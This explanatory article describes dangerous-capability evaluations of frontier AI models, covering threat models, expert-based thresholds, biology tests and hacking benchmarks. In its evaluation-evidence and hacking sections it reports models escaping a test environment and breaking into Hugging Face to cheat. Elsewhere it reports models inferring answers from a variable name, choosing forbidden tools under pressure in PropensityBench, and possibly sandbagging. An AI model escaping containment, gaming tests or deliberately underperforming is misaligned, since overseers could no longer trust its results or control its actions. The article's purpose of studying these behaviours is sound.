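# Dangerous-capability evaluations of frontier AI models and the levels in which their results are reported

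## What a dangerous-capability evaluation is

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model has an ability that could contribute to very large harm, either because people misuse the model or because the model itself misuses the ability. The companies that build the most capable models test for hacking, help with biological and chemical weapons, long unsupervised work, AI research and, in some cases, persuasion. They combine the many scores in each field into one graded level, which determines the protections the model needs.

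Dangerous-capability evaluations test frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) counts a model as frontier if it comes close to or exceeds the average capability of the most capable existing models and also differs from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. A more capable model can do more things, including harmful ones, and researchers understand new kinds of model less well. The EU's AI Act similarly applies its "systemic risk" duties to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and it presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters of the safety chapter in the Act's Code of Practice assumed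 that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under those duties.

### Why developers test before release

The abilities of such a model arise in training rather than being programmed one by one, and developers often discover them afterwards, sometimes only once the public has the model. Release lets many more people try things with it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, points out that a developer cannot take back a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, once anyone can download them. It also notes that users can remove the protections fairly easily. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can still change or withdraw the model, which helps against harms that build up gradually but does little against a sudden one.

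Some dangers arise before a model is released. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of frontier developers, distinguishes misuse by people with few resources, which usually requires a widely available model, from abilities that matter during development. A model that acts unexpectedly on its own or deceives its testers could do damage inside the company, and sophisticated thieves might steal its weights. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that early tests of an unreleased model, Astra, could not rule out the top level on its scale for hacking. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on September 3, the company encrypted stored copies of the model, tightened access and paused internal work that did not meet the new rules. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, including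 its safety tests and ratings. California's law SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires certain developers to produce a report before release, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) explains.

### The 2023 framework

Before GPT-4 and Claude were released more widely, the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, tested whether they could spread and sustain themselves. Shevlane and colleagues, 21 researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes, then supplied the framework that later work adopted. They distinguished dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which measure its propensity, meaning what it tends to do with its abilities. They also listed nine dangerous capabilities and described the list as incomplete.

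| Capability | What the model could do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems and avoid detection |
| Deception | Make false statements that people believe and keep the story consistent |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shift people's beliefs, even towards falsehoods, and move them to act against their usual standards |
| Political strategy | Plan how an actor gains and uses influence among many others |
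| Weapons acquisition | Help someone obtain existing weapons or build new ones |
| Long-horizon planning | Make plans of many dependent steps and adapt them to obstacles |
| AI development | Build new AI systems or adapt existing ones to dangerous tasks |
| Situational awareness | Recognise that it is a model, and tell training, testing and ordinary use apart |
| Self-proliferation | Leave its computing environment, copy itself elsewhere and pay for its own computing |

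Most of these capabilities are useful for attack, but situational awareness is included because a model that can tell a test from ordinary use could behave well during the test and badly otherwise. The worst cases would combine several capabilities, though the model need not have them all, since a user, a hired worker or another AI system can supply the missing ones. Companies have since settled on a shorter list, which leaves out political strategy. The Frontier Model Forum names weapons of mass destruction, advanced hacking and autonomous AI research as the typical subjects of evaluation, and some developers also test for deception.

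In the 2023 paper, "extreme" risk meant damage on the order of tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars, or disruption of the social and political order as grave as a war between states. Under SB 53, a "catastrophic" risk begins at death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). That threshold is at least a hundred times lower, so "dangerous" can cover very different amounts of harm depending on who uses the word.

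Shevlane and colleagues also proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned and pursues aims its developer did not intend. One practical reason for this rule is that a developer can test what a model is able to do, but not how every future user will behave. They also expected alignment tests to be harder to build than capability tests, because good behaviour in a narrow test is weak evidence of how a model will behave when it has a real opportunity to cause harm. The rule does not estimate the probability of harm, so two models with the same abilities get the same rating even if one has excellent protections and the other has none. Developers can use the rule to decide how much protection to build, but someone still has to work out how likely harm is once that protection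 is in place.

### From threat model to safeguards

A test score means little without a description of the harm it bears on. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". A threat model describes that pathway by stating who could cause which harm, by which steps, and what an AI model would add. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed common framework for these tests, also requires a threat model before any capability is called dangerous.

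In an invented example, a small criminal gang wants to shut down the computers of a region's hospitals and demand a ransom. Security specialists review the steps of the attack and find that the gang could already manage most of them. It has money, time and access to a few office computers, but no member can get from an office computer to the critical servers. That missing skill is the bottleneck, and a model that supplied it would enable the gang to carry out the attack.

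The developer now needs a test task that represents the bottleneck. It builds 20 closed practice networks, places the model on an office computer in each, and counts a success when the model retrieves a marked file from the server. Professional security testers succeed in 12 of the same networks, and their score is called the expert baseline. The developer also uses 12 as its indicative threshold, the score it treats as a sign that a model may have reached the capability threshold. The capability threshold is a written description, such as "the model enables people without training to break into well-defended networks".

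The ordinary version of the model refuses most of the tasks and solves three. This is good evidence about its refusals but not about its ability. So the developer also tests a helpful-only model, a version trained not to refuse, with suitable tools and plenty of computing time. This effort to bring out a model's best performance is called elicitation. The helpful-only model solves 14 tasks. Since 14 is above 12, the company's safety staff review the evidence and move the model to a higher level on a graded scale. The level comes with safeguards, which are measures that stop a capability from causing harm, such as refusals, filters, restricted access and security for the weights. The gang's requests would now go through a filter, and only security firms that had proved their identity could use the full ability.

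Uplift is how much better people do with the model than with a stated alternative, such as internet search, and none of these numbers measures it. If untrained volunteers get into two of the 20 networks with internet search and nine with the model, the uplift is seven networks. If they could already get into nine with free software, the model would add nothing over that software, regardless of its score when tested alone.

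The biology part of OpenAI's Astra system card follows the same chain. The actor is a novice who wants to create a known biological threat. OpenAI supposes that a main bottleneck is laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and hands-on knowledge. It ran four tests of this skill, and Astra passed the indicative threshold on three. As a precaution, OpenAI therefore treats the model as having reached the level in question, though it acknowledges that laboratory experiments with people might change that judgment. The meaning of "expert level" depends a good deal on which expert the developer picks. On one of the four tests, which asks about virology troubleshooting, 36 virologists averaged 22.1%, but OpenAI set the threshold at 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores.

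Developers do not put every model through all of these tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they can first compare a new model with one already judged safe, and if the new model scores consistently lower, it may need no further testing. These comparisons take days. Tests of a bottleneck take from a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold, and simulations of a whole scenario with human participants may be too expensive to run for every new model.

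The early links depend most on judgement. If specialists pick the wrong bottleneck, a model can fail the test and still help an attacker in a way nobody measured, and two models that each fail at a different step might complete both steps when used together. Developers also write their own threat models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 25% for outside validation of its risk models because only an internal group approves them. OpenAI has since shown its biological scenarios to selected outsiders for feedback and validation, but does not publish them because the details could help an attacker.

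### Same capability, different risk

Suppose that two models, A and B, each solve 14 of the 20 practice networks, so their capability on this test is the same. A's developer runs it on its own computers, behind filters and identity checks, and A usually declines to enter a network without proof of permission. Anyone can download B, which has no filter and usually does what its user asks. The models differ in propensity and safeguards, and therefore in risk, which is the likelihood and severity of the resulting harm. The gang can get the skill it lacks by downloading B. To get the same help from A, it would have to persuade the model and get past the filters, or steal the weights.

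The danger also depends on who uses the model. A state's own hackers can already move across a hospital network, so neither model changes much for them. CSIS compares this to a ladder with some rungs already in place, where the danger lies in the rungs a model adds for a particular actor. A missing rung, such as laboratory access or nuclear material, can still keep the harm out of reach. A model can be dangerous without being misaligned, since it can obey a malicious user, and a misaligned model may be too weak to do much damage.

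The evidence suggests that a developer cannot infer a model's propensity from its capability. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave models simulated tools for hacking, self-proliferation and work with biological and chemical agents, so that a model's own skill hardly mattered. Each of the 5,874 tasks offered a safe tool and a forbidden one for the same job, with an explicit warning about the forbidden one. The safe tool returned errors, and the researchers added pressure such as a shortage of time or money. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score for choosing the forbidden tool, at 79.0%, and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest. The score for o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the forbidden tool had a harmless-sounding name, though its description and the warning stayed the same. General capability was largely unrelated to these scores. The scenarios are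 artificial and were generated by a language model, so the percentages don't predict how models would behave in real work, but they show that models given the same tools can differ widely in what they choose. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found a milder version of this, in which traits such as risk aversion led to predictable differences in performance between systems of similar ability.

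Tests of propensity are still less extensive than tests of capability. For example, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model built for programming, has a chapter on propensities that includes only one assessment, of honesty.

### Who runs the tests, and on what evidence

Developers do most of the testing. They know how they built the model and have the deepest access to it, and most keep their testers in a separate team from the people who build it. Government institutes and outside organisations also test models. For Astra, OpenAI brought in SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, for biology and Irregular, a security company, for hacking, while the UK AI Security Institute examined how far monitors could follow the model's reasoning. The institute did not have time to complete the part of its work in which the model acts over many steps. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues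 (2026) found in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time, all of which can weaken their conclusions.

These groups collect four kinds of evidence. Question tests are cheap and easy to repeat, and they measure knowledge and judgement through written answers. Agent tasks require the model to act through a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools, keep notes and work over many steps. The hospital-network test above is an example. Experiments with people compare a group that has the model with a group that does not. They are the most direct measure of uplift, but also the slowest. The fourth kind is observation outside tests, including misuse that companies detect and unplanned incidents. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in one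 of its hacking evaluations had escaped their closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, although nobody had set them that task. There they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation.

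## Question and prediction tests in biology and chemistry

Developers cannot test a model by having it help build a real biological weapon, so they test parts of the work that they can study safely. Most of these tests are written questions about laboratory problems. To test more advanced abilities, developers have the model predict the results of real experiments. Chemistry gets less attention. OpenAI gives Astra a single rating for biology and chemistry and relies on biology tests for it, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. Readers learn little about chemistry from that rating.

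### Why developers test troubleshooting

A protocol, the written procedure for an experiment, rarely contains everything a person needs to carry it out. Experienced scientists also know how a healthy sample looks, how hard to shake a tube and which steps tend to fail. They learn much of this tacit knowledge through practice or from colleagues. Troubleshooting is the related skill of working out why an experiment failed. A student who ruins a sample by mixing it too roughly may not know what went wrong, but a colleague who once made the same mistake can recognise it.

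The novice OpenAI has in mind for its High level can find facts with a search engine but usually has no experienced colleague to ask. A model that could fill that role would add something a search engine does not, so OpenAI looked for questions that textbooks do not answer. In its test of tacit knowledge, some questions are meant to be obscure to anyone who does not know people in the field, and others to anyone who has not tried the procedure.

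### Astra's four tests for the High level

The virology test comes from SecureBio. Each question describes a laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it marks every true statement and no false one. Random guesses are rarely correct, since four statements allow 15 different answers and ten allow 1,023, assuming that at least one statement is true.

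For ProtocolQA, OpenAI took multiple-choice questions from FutureHouse, a research organisation, and made them harder by requiring short written answers. Each question introduces a glaring error into a common published protocol, describes the result and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI built the tacit-knowledge test with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and never published it. Its questions each have four answer choices, and they cover all five stages into which OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat.

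TroubleshootingBench is based on 52 protocols that scientists with PhDs had used in their own laboratories. Scientists who had adapted a protocol from a publication had to change several steps substantially. The scientists wrote three questions about each protocol, each with a subtle or realistic mistake and the failed outcome it leads to. Because the protocols are not online, contamination (the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data) is unlikely.

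| Test | Questions | Experts in the baseline | Threshold | Raw score | Refusal-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 36 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 19 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | Not stated | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 12 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

### Where the thresholds come from

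Testers obtain an expert baseline by recruiting specialists to answer the questions and ranking their scores. For three of the tests, OpenAI uses the 80th percentile as its threshold, which is the score that about four fifths of the specialists do not exceed. It estimated the virology threshold by rounding up 30.8%, the 78th-percentile score among SecureBio's experts. A model above such a threshold outscores most of the recruited experts, though the standard for "expert" can be modest. Participants in the ProtocolQA baseline had PhDs but needed only a little over a year of laboratory experience.

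These groups are small, so one unusually strong or weak participant could noticeably shift the threshold. In a group of 12, the 80th percentile is close to the second- or third-best score.

OpenAI set the 80% threshold in the tacit-knowledge test differently, by taking the most common expert answer to each question and grading those answers as if one person had given them. A group's most common answers are usually right more often than a typical member's, because individual mistakes tend to scatter over the wrong choices. Guessing would also score about 25% on four-choice questions and almost nothing on questions with written answers. The 80% threshold therefore can't be compared directly with TroubleshootingBench's 36.4% as a measure of how much ability each test demands.

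ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench both test troubleshooting with written answers, yet Astra fails the first and passes the second. ProtocolQA was easier for the experts, as one would expect of glaring errors in well-known procedures, but harder for Astra. Different experts took the two tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that questions that are difficult for people are not always difficult for a model. If so, whether a model counts as "better than experts" depends partly on which questions the developer chooses.

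### Counting refusals as correct answers

Astra refuses some of the questions because its training discourages help with dangerous biology, and it gives cautious partial answers to others. OpenAI identifies both kinds of response and counts them all as correct to get an upper bound on the model's knowledge.

On the 60-question tacit-knowledge test, Astra's raw score of 63.33% corresponds to 38 correct answers and its adjusted score of 90% to 54. Astra therefore refused or partly withheld 16 answers and got six wrong. The 80% threshold is 48 correct answers, so Astra is ten below it before the adjustment and six above it after.

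The adjustment assumes that Astra would have answered all 16 withheld questions correctly. This is unlikely, since it got only 38 of the other 44 right, or 86%. But it would need only ten of the 16 to reach the threshold, and at the same rate it would get about 14. If it guessed on all 16, it would get about four, for a total of 70%. Astra probably belongs above the threshold, unless the questions it refuses are much harder for it than the rest.

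Of the four tests, this is the only one where the adjustment changes the outcome. Astra passes the virology test and TroubleshootingBench on its raw scores, and it would fail ProtocolQA even if every refused answer were right.

An adjusted score is less useful for comparing models, because it rises whenever a model refuses a question it would have got wrong. A model that refused everything would score 100%. Astra refused notably more than its predecessors on some tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some reported scores mostly to safety training, not to new ability. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) excludes refused questions, a method that would give Astra 86% on the tacit-knowledge test. This avoids rewarding refusals, but the score then covers only the questions the model answered. Testing a helpful-only model would remove most of the guesswork, and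 OpenAI does this for its Critical tests.

OpenAI suspects that the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench are close to saturation, meaning that models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them, and it may retire both. Two of the current four tests would then remain, one that Astra passes easily and one that it fails.

### Prediction tests for the Critical level

The Critical level covers, among other things, help for experts who want to develop a new kind of threat. OpenAI supposes that original ideas and biological design are important bottlenecks for these experts. It tests design through prediction, because a scientist who can predict which variant of a protein will work needs fewer laboratory trials. The model receives part of the data from a real experiment and has to predict the rest. OpenAI chose four experiments that are less dangerous than the work they stand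 in for, and three of them use unpublished data.

OpenAI kept only one test from earlier system cards. Dyno Therapeutics developed the test, which concerns the shell of a virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. The model receives 5,000 variants with their measured results and predicts how well another 1,100 will package. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order matches the measured order and 0 if the two are unrelated. A simple method based on a freely available protein model scores 0.288. Astra scored 0.528, below the threshold of 0.600. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.529.

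Another test uses 411 small changes to a well-studied human protein. The model receives the effects of about half of them on the protein's function and predicts the effects of the others. The score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Astra scored 0.40, below the threshold of 0.60, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.30. The helpful-only version of Astra scored slightly lower than the ordinary one, at 0.35, so refusals do not explain the shortfall.

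In a third test, the model ranks the surface proteins of several animal viruses by how readily they allow entry into cells. Academic researchers had already measured this entry using particles that could not reproduce. Astra scored 0.42 and its helpful-only version 0.45 on a combined measure with a threshold of 0.75.

The last test follows viruses that infect bacteria, not people, as they evolve alongside their hosts over 30 days. At each stage the model predicts which mutations will appear next. Its score rises as it gives less probability to the mutations that did appear, so lower scores are better. Astra scored 13.13 and the helpful-only version 12.58, against a threshold of 9.40. If OpenAI averages natural logarithms over the mutations, as is usual for this measure, a model at the threshold would typically give the mutations that appeared about 40 times as much probability as Astra did.

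These four thresholds are opinions about how good a prediction would have to be before it mattered, not scores that human experts achieved. OpenAI set the virus-shell threshold using guidance from experts inside and outside the company. It set the other three using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. For the evolution test, it also used a simple forecast based on which genes and positions had mutated repeatedly in other runs of the experiment. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and says that three of them were difficult to set. The choice of threshold could decide the result in the protein test, where Astra's score would have been right at a threshold of 0.40, but Astra is much further from the thresholds in the cell-entry and evolution tests.

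OpenAI argues that the protein test is narrower than open-ended design, so a model that does poorly on it probably has limited ability at the harder task too. That inference holds only if design depends on this kind of numerical prediction. A model could instead get good results by running specialised software, an area where Astra did improve. When SecureBio asked models to reproduce biological AI tools from published papers, OpenAI reports that Astra's helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks.

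### Two tests that OpenAI retired

Until Astra, OpenAI also used a test that gave the model five similar proteins and asked it to find the one that binds to a given target. OpenAI chose candidates that all scored well on standard prediction software, so that the model could not simply pick the one with the best score, and did not tell the model how many of the five bind. Astra and its helpful-only version both scored 0.0%, against a threshold of 30%.

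When OpenAI read the transcripts, it found that some interim versions of the model had worked out from a variable name in the test environment, which included "single_true", that only one candidate binds. The name did not reveal which candidate was right. But a model that knows there is exactly one can guess at random, without any knowledge of biology, and succeed a fifth of the time, which is two thirds of the threshold.

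The score of zero is also hard to interpret, because random picks would have done better. In November 2026, OpenAI published laboratory results that suggest more ability than that score does. Its *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that proteins designed by the models showed evidence of binding across five targets. Designing a protein that binds is a different task from picking one of five near-identical candidates, and the retired test evidently revealed little about how well the models design proteins.

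The other retired test asked for DNA sequences that bind strongly to certain proteins that control genes. OpenAI compared Astra's designs with those of Ledidi, a free design program, and Astra won 11.27% of the comparisons, far below the 90% threshold. The scoring was weak because other AI models judged the designs and no laboratory checked whether the sequences would bind. A capable model could raise its score by learning to exploit mistakes in the judging models, and OpenAI expected such gains to become harder to distinguish from progress in biology.

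### What changed with GPT-6.2

In October, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covered the same four prediction tests for a model built for the life sciences. The following month, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separated the tests used for High and Critical from "additional informational assessments". OpenAI again rated its top model, now GPT-6.2 Astra, High in biology. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that scores fell slightly on the High tests and rose slightly overall on the Critical tests. He doubts that the model belongs at Critical but is not confident, partly because he worries about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

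SecureBio's results are similarly mixed. The new model scored about 61% on the virology test, roughly three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra and far above an expert baseline of 21.6%. It scored about the same on a newer version that is harder to pass through shortcuts, so shortcuts probably do not explain much of the result. It did worse than earlier models on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge.

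OpenAI also added exploratory tests that are closer to a researcher's work, and *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes their descriptions. In Bio-Probe, which uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. In EUREKA-Bench, the model develops new methods for prediction tasks in biology, and OpenAI grades each method's accuracy and novelty separately.

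A third new test, from Sequitur Research, simulates several weeks of laboratory work on three harmless organisms. The model must plan the experiments, operate simulated instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance. The test covers much that a written question leaves out, but a novice would not have a laboratory as advanced and well equipped as the simulated one. OpenAI has not yet decided what score would be concerning.

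OpenAI also invited two leading pandemic scientists to see whether a helpful-only version of the model would produce ideas for new threats. Turner reports that they concluded the model struggled to combine known concepts into anything original. They were told to use short, open-ended prompts, like someone without specialist knowledge who is looking for ideas. The exercise is therefore better evidence of what a novice could get from the model than of what an expert could get with sustained effort, although help for experts is a central part of the Critical level.

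### Anthropic's evidence about rare experts

Anthropic similarly asks whether a model can replace the rare experts whose skills limit the development of new weapons. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 covers tests including virology questions, long virology tasks, creative biology, computational biology and probing by experts. In 2026, it became harder to rule out a danger with tests like these. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model saturated many concrete tests and that Anthropic had to make judgement calls to conclude that catastrophic risks remained low.

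Anthropic now gives much weight to its models' remaining weaknesses and to comparisons between models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of replacing rare experts. Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, it reported that the newer model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across its tests. Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, and these limited its ability to replace such experts. In May, Anthropic had similarly concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model did not surpass its most capable one.

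This evidence has an advantage over a single score, because a model that answers most questions correctly may still make mistakes that only an expert would catch, in which case a team using it would still need an expert. But the comparisons rely on Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5.1. If that judgement was wrong, finding that Opus 5.5 is similar repeats the error. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also includes an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, so conclusions from before and after that change may not be fully comparable.

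### Whether good answers amount to laboratory skill

Critics of question tests can object that answering questions differs from working in a laboratory. Whoever writes a troubleshooting question has already noticed the relevant details, put them into words and made sure that an answer exists, while a novice at a bench has to notice the details and then carry out the advice by hand. OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which says that everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, and that existing tests built on figures from scientific papers may miss that ambiguity. To address this, the company published BioBasicsBench in November 2026, a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data.

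OpenAI's case for the tests starts from its threat model, in which a novice can do the physical work but lacks advice. The questions measure the quality of the advice a model gives. OpenAI has also tried to bring the questions closer to laboratory practice by asking for written answers instead of multiple choice and by using protocols that scientists have followed. It does not treat a pass as proof that a novice would succeed. The High rating is a precaution, and laboratory trials with novices could still overturn it.

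This is a good defence of the High rating. If the questions exaggerate how much the model would help, the main harm is that its safeguards are stronger than necessary and it refuses some requests from legitimate biologists. The defence does not apply to the Critical level, where OpenAI relies on low scores to conclude that a model does not need stronger safeguards. OpenAI says that its tests give only a lower bound on ability, and that better prompts, further training or more time could bring out more. If the prediction tests miss a skill that matters for designing a new threat, the model's safeguards will be too weak.

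## Hacking tasks in closed test environments

In hacking tests, unlike biology tests, the model can do the dangerous work itself, as long as the computers it attacks belong to the testers and are cut off from all others. Testers can choose how closely to imitate a real attack. Realistic tests are expensive to build and run, so developers began with simple ones and moved to more realistic ones as models mastered them.

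Most of the tests concern vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in software that let an attacker make it do something its owner does not want. An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is a fix for one. A zero-day is a vulnerability the software's makers do not yet know about.

| Type of test | What the model receives | What counts as success | What the test leaves out |
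|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzle | A small system with a deliberate weakness | Retrieving a hidden piece of text | Large real programs, defenders |
| Reproducing a known vulnerability | Real software and a description of the flaw | An input that makes the program crash | Turning the crash into control |
| Exploiting a known vulnerability | Real software and details of the flaw | Running the model's own code on the target | Finding the flaw, the rest of the attack |
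| Cyber range | A simulated network and a goal | Reaching the goal | Usually defenders and real users |
| Expert-led assessment | Current real software and a goal | A working exploit for a zero-day, which experts check | A live victim, defenders |

### Capture-the-flag puzzles

These puzzles come from competitions in which security specialists race to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. They are easy to grade because the flag is either right or wrong. They are also easier than real attacks in one way, because the puzzle's designer guarantees that a solution exists and leaves out most of the irrelevant code that would surround the weakness in a real system.

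In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 finished 25th in one of the year's hardest hacking competitions, ahead of 93% of the human competitors. Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 puzzles in Cybench, a public collection drawn from four hacking competitions. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89% of them on a single attempt and Sonnet 4.6 solved 96%. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both solved all 35, saturating the benchmark.

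The UK AI Security Institute wrote harder tasks, on which the models of spring 2026 still scored differently. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates on the institute's expert-level tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 48.6% for Opus 4.7. By September, OpenAI had retired the internal capture-the-flag test it once used for its High level.

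Models can score near the maximum on a test without having memorised it. For Astra's system card, OpenAI added SRE-Bench, which measures whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Its 262 tasks are based on 19 privately written programs, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training. A task counts as solved only if the model meets all six of its objectives. Given four attempts at each task, Astra solved 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. The test was therefore already nearly useless for measuring models after Astra when OpenAI introduced it.

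### Reproducing known vulnerabilities

Tests of this kind use flaws that once existed in real software. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes one of the largest, CyberGym, which covers 1,507 vulnerabilities in 188 projects. The model succeeds if it writes an input that triggers the flaw and crashes the program. It has to find its way through a large, real program rather than a puzzle designed for the test, which makes the task closer to a security researcher's work. However, a crash usually only stops the program, and an attacker typically wants to control it.

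Grading is also harder, because a program can crash for a reason other than the intended flaw. In SEC-bench Pro, models try to discover 183 vulnerabilities in two browser engines. OpenAI found that the public grading software could not reliably trace a crash to the intended flaw, so it added a second AI agent that reads the first agent's work and checks whether repairing the intended part of the program stops the crash.

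*CVE-Bench*, published in 2025, required models to exploit vulnerabilities in web applications, not just cause a crash. It used real vulnerabilities on the grounds that capture-the-flag tests were too abstract. According to Lee and Brumley, the best agents originally completed up to 13% of its tasks. OpenAI has since also retired this test as saturated.

### ExploitBench and OpenAI's newer version

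Lee and Brumley designed ExploitBench to measure how far a model gets from reaching a flaw towards taking control. They chose 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Google protects V8 heavily and offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each of these flaws. The model receives the source code, a short description, the patch and standard programming tools, but no example of an input that triggers the flaw. It has 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one action.

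ExploitBench has 16 graded steps, from reaching the faulty code, through crashes and partial control of the program's memory, to running any code the attacker wants. A grading program uses random values that change every time to check the steps that involve memory, so a model cannot pass them by claiming success or repeating a remembered answer. The test leaves out much of a browser attack because the model works only on V8, not on a complete copy of Chrome.

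In the May 2026 paper, eight publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and caused crashes. Of these, only GPT-5.5 reached the final step, on one vulnerability, and it needed OpenAI's own scaffold. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, reached the final step on 18 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

Less than four months later, OpenAI reported a score of 100% for Astra, even at the lowest reasoning setting it tried. Sol scored 78.5%, according to the launch figures reproduced by Penligent, a security company. OpenAI gives full credit for a vulnerability if any of five attempts reaches the final step, so Astra reached that step at least once for all 41 vulnerabilities.

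OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated this result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended vulnerability, then recalled a different one and used it to reach the final step.

To reduce the problem, OpenAI built an internal version from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that became public after the period covered by Astra's training data, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39.0% on this version and Sol scored 11.5%. Both scores depend on the access OpenAI gives to approved security users, and the default version of Astra is more restricted.

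The fall from 100% to 39.0% probably overstates how much Astra relied on memory. The scores of 39.0% and 11.5% are probably averages over repeated attempts, since counting how many of the 20 flaws a model exploited at least once would give a multiple of 5%. An average is a stricter measure than the best of five attempts. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. The comparison between the two models is more reliable because both faced the same flaws, and Astra succeeded more than three times as often. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test, which it could not have learned from published accounts.

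### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (2026) covers a wider range of software. OpenAI's version has 869 tasks: 502 on ordinary programs, 181 on V8 and 186 on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model gets more help than in ExploitBench because each task includes an input that triggers the flaw. The model has to turn that input into an exploit that runs code on a separate target machine and retrieves a flag. It gets no credit for partial progress.

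An AI judge also checks that the exploit used the intended vulnerability. Under this rule, Astra's success in ExploitBench with a remembered flaw would have counted as a failure. The rule makes the score a better measure of skill at exploiting a particular vulnerability, but a real attacker can use any flaw that works. A model that fails a task because it found an easier way in could therefore be more dangerous than its score suggests.

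In the original experiments, which ran with safeguards disabled, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks within two hours and GPT-5.5 solved 120, about 17% and 13% of the total of 898 given by Lee and Brumley. The researchers had also switched off some standard defences in the target software. Turning them on reduced the success rates substantially, though some attacks still worked.

For Astra, OpenAI replaced the time limit with a cap on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Astra solved 42.4% of the tasks and Sol 30.3%, according to Penligent. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the two-hour limit penalised slow models. Lee and Brumley note that some models got about eight times as many turns as others within that limit. OpenAI also used an updated version of ExploitGym that stays offline throughout, partly to make escape harder. The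 agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had been working on ExploitGym.

Anthropic's later models appear to have improved more gradually. *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of Anthropic's system card, reports that Mythos 5 scored far above Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development, but only modestly above Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had already led the ExploitBench and ExploitGym results in May, so even a modest gain put Mythos 5 at a high level.

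### Simulated company networks

An exploit typically gives an attacker control of one program or machine. To steal a company's research, the attacker may also have to find it, move between machines and recover when something fails. A cyber range tests this longer process on a simulated network.

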